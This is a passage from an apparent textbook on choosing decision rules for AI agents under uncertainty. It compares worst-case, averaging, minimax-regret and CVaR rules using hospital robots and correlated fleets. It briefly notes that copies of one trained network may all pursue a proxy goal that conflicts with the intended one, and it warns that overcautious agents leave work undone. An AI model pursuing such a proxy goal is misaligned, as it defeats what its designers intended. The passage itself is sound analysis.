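Suppose Idle returns −150 in every world instead of 0. The lowest returns are then −200 for Fast, −20 for Careful and −150 for Idle, so the worst-case rule selects Careful. It would do so whenever Idle returned less than −20. The rule's extreme caution in the original example came from assuming that staying in the dock carried no penalty.

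The same action can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. A hospital robot can safely stop in its dock, but if it stops in a narrow corridor it may block a patient on the way to surgery. A useful fallback therefore has to specify how the agent gets to a safe place and who takes over its work.

The harm from stopping also depends on how many agents stop at once. Porters can cover for one idle robot, but if a software update makes a thousand robots too uncertain to act on the same morning, there may be nobody to cover for them. Designers who test a cautious system only by counting accidents will miss the work it leaves undone. In the bandit experiment of Bengio and colleagues, for instance, the strictest guardrails kept the agent alive but left it with little reward.

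### Matching the rule to the circumstances

The choice of rule depends on whether mistakes are reversible, how many copies of the system the designers deploy, whether those copies fail together, and how reliable the probabilities and the list of candidate environments are.

| Rule | Conditions that favour it | How it most easily goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Recoverable mistakes, many independent deployments, and probabilities clearly on one side of the break-even point | A rare environment is more likely than the designers guessed |
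| Worst case over priors | Experts who agree on a range of probabilities but not on a number | The range is too narrow, or so wide that no action seems worthwhile |
| Worst case over environments | Irreversible harm, a list of credible environments and a cheap fallback | One far-fetched environment decides everything |
| Minimax regret | No usable prior, a known best return in each environment, and an agent that can tell the environments apart | A large but remote opportunity makes the agent reckless |
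| CVaR or a chance constraint | A measured distribution and an agreed tolerance for failure | Deployment differs from that distribution |

The conditions for minimax regret hold well in the cheese-seeking mouse's mazes but less well in the hospital, where the robot can't see whether a ramp is slippery.

Correlation between copies can change which policy is better, even when the decision rule and the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a company runs robots in a thousand hospitals and judges policies by CVaR at q = 0.10, applied to the average return of the whole fleet. If each hospital independently has a 2% chance of being like world C, the fleet's average under Fast will almost always lie between 88 and 94. Its CVaR is about 88, so Fast is better than Careful, which averages 77.2. If all thousand hospitals share the same world, the CVaR is 8 for Fast and 52 for Careful, as it was for a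 single robot. Copies of one trained network are closer to this shared-world case if they have the same proxy goal, since they will all pursue it wherever it conflicts with the intended one.

Shared failures also make a trial more informative. If the hospitals are independent, one trial reveals nothing about the rest. If they are all alike and an accident is recoverable, the company can run Fast in one hospital, learn which world it is in, and use the best policy for that world in the other 999. The fleet then averages almost 95.6, the most that perfect information could achieve. But if the first accident is irreversible and affects everyone, the company needs to avoid the trial, so reversibility matters most when failures are shared.

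Some rules depend more than others on which environments are listed. Adding a far-fetched world barely changes the averages. If its probability is one in a billion and every moving robot loses 10,000 points there, the averages for Fast and Careful drop by about 0.00001. Under the worst-case rule, the same addition keeps the robot in its dock. Minimax regret now does so too, because Careful's largest regret becomes 10,000 and Idle's is still 100. Designers who use either rule therefore have to judge which worlds are too improbable to list, even though neither rule uses probabilities.
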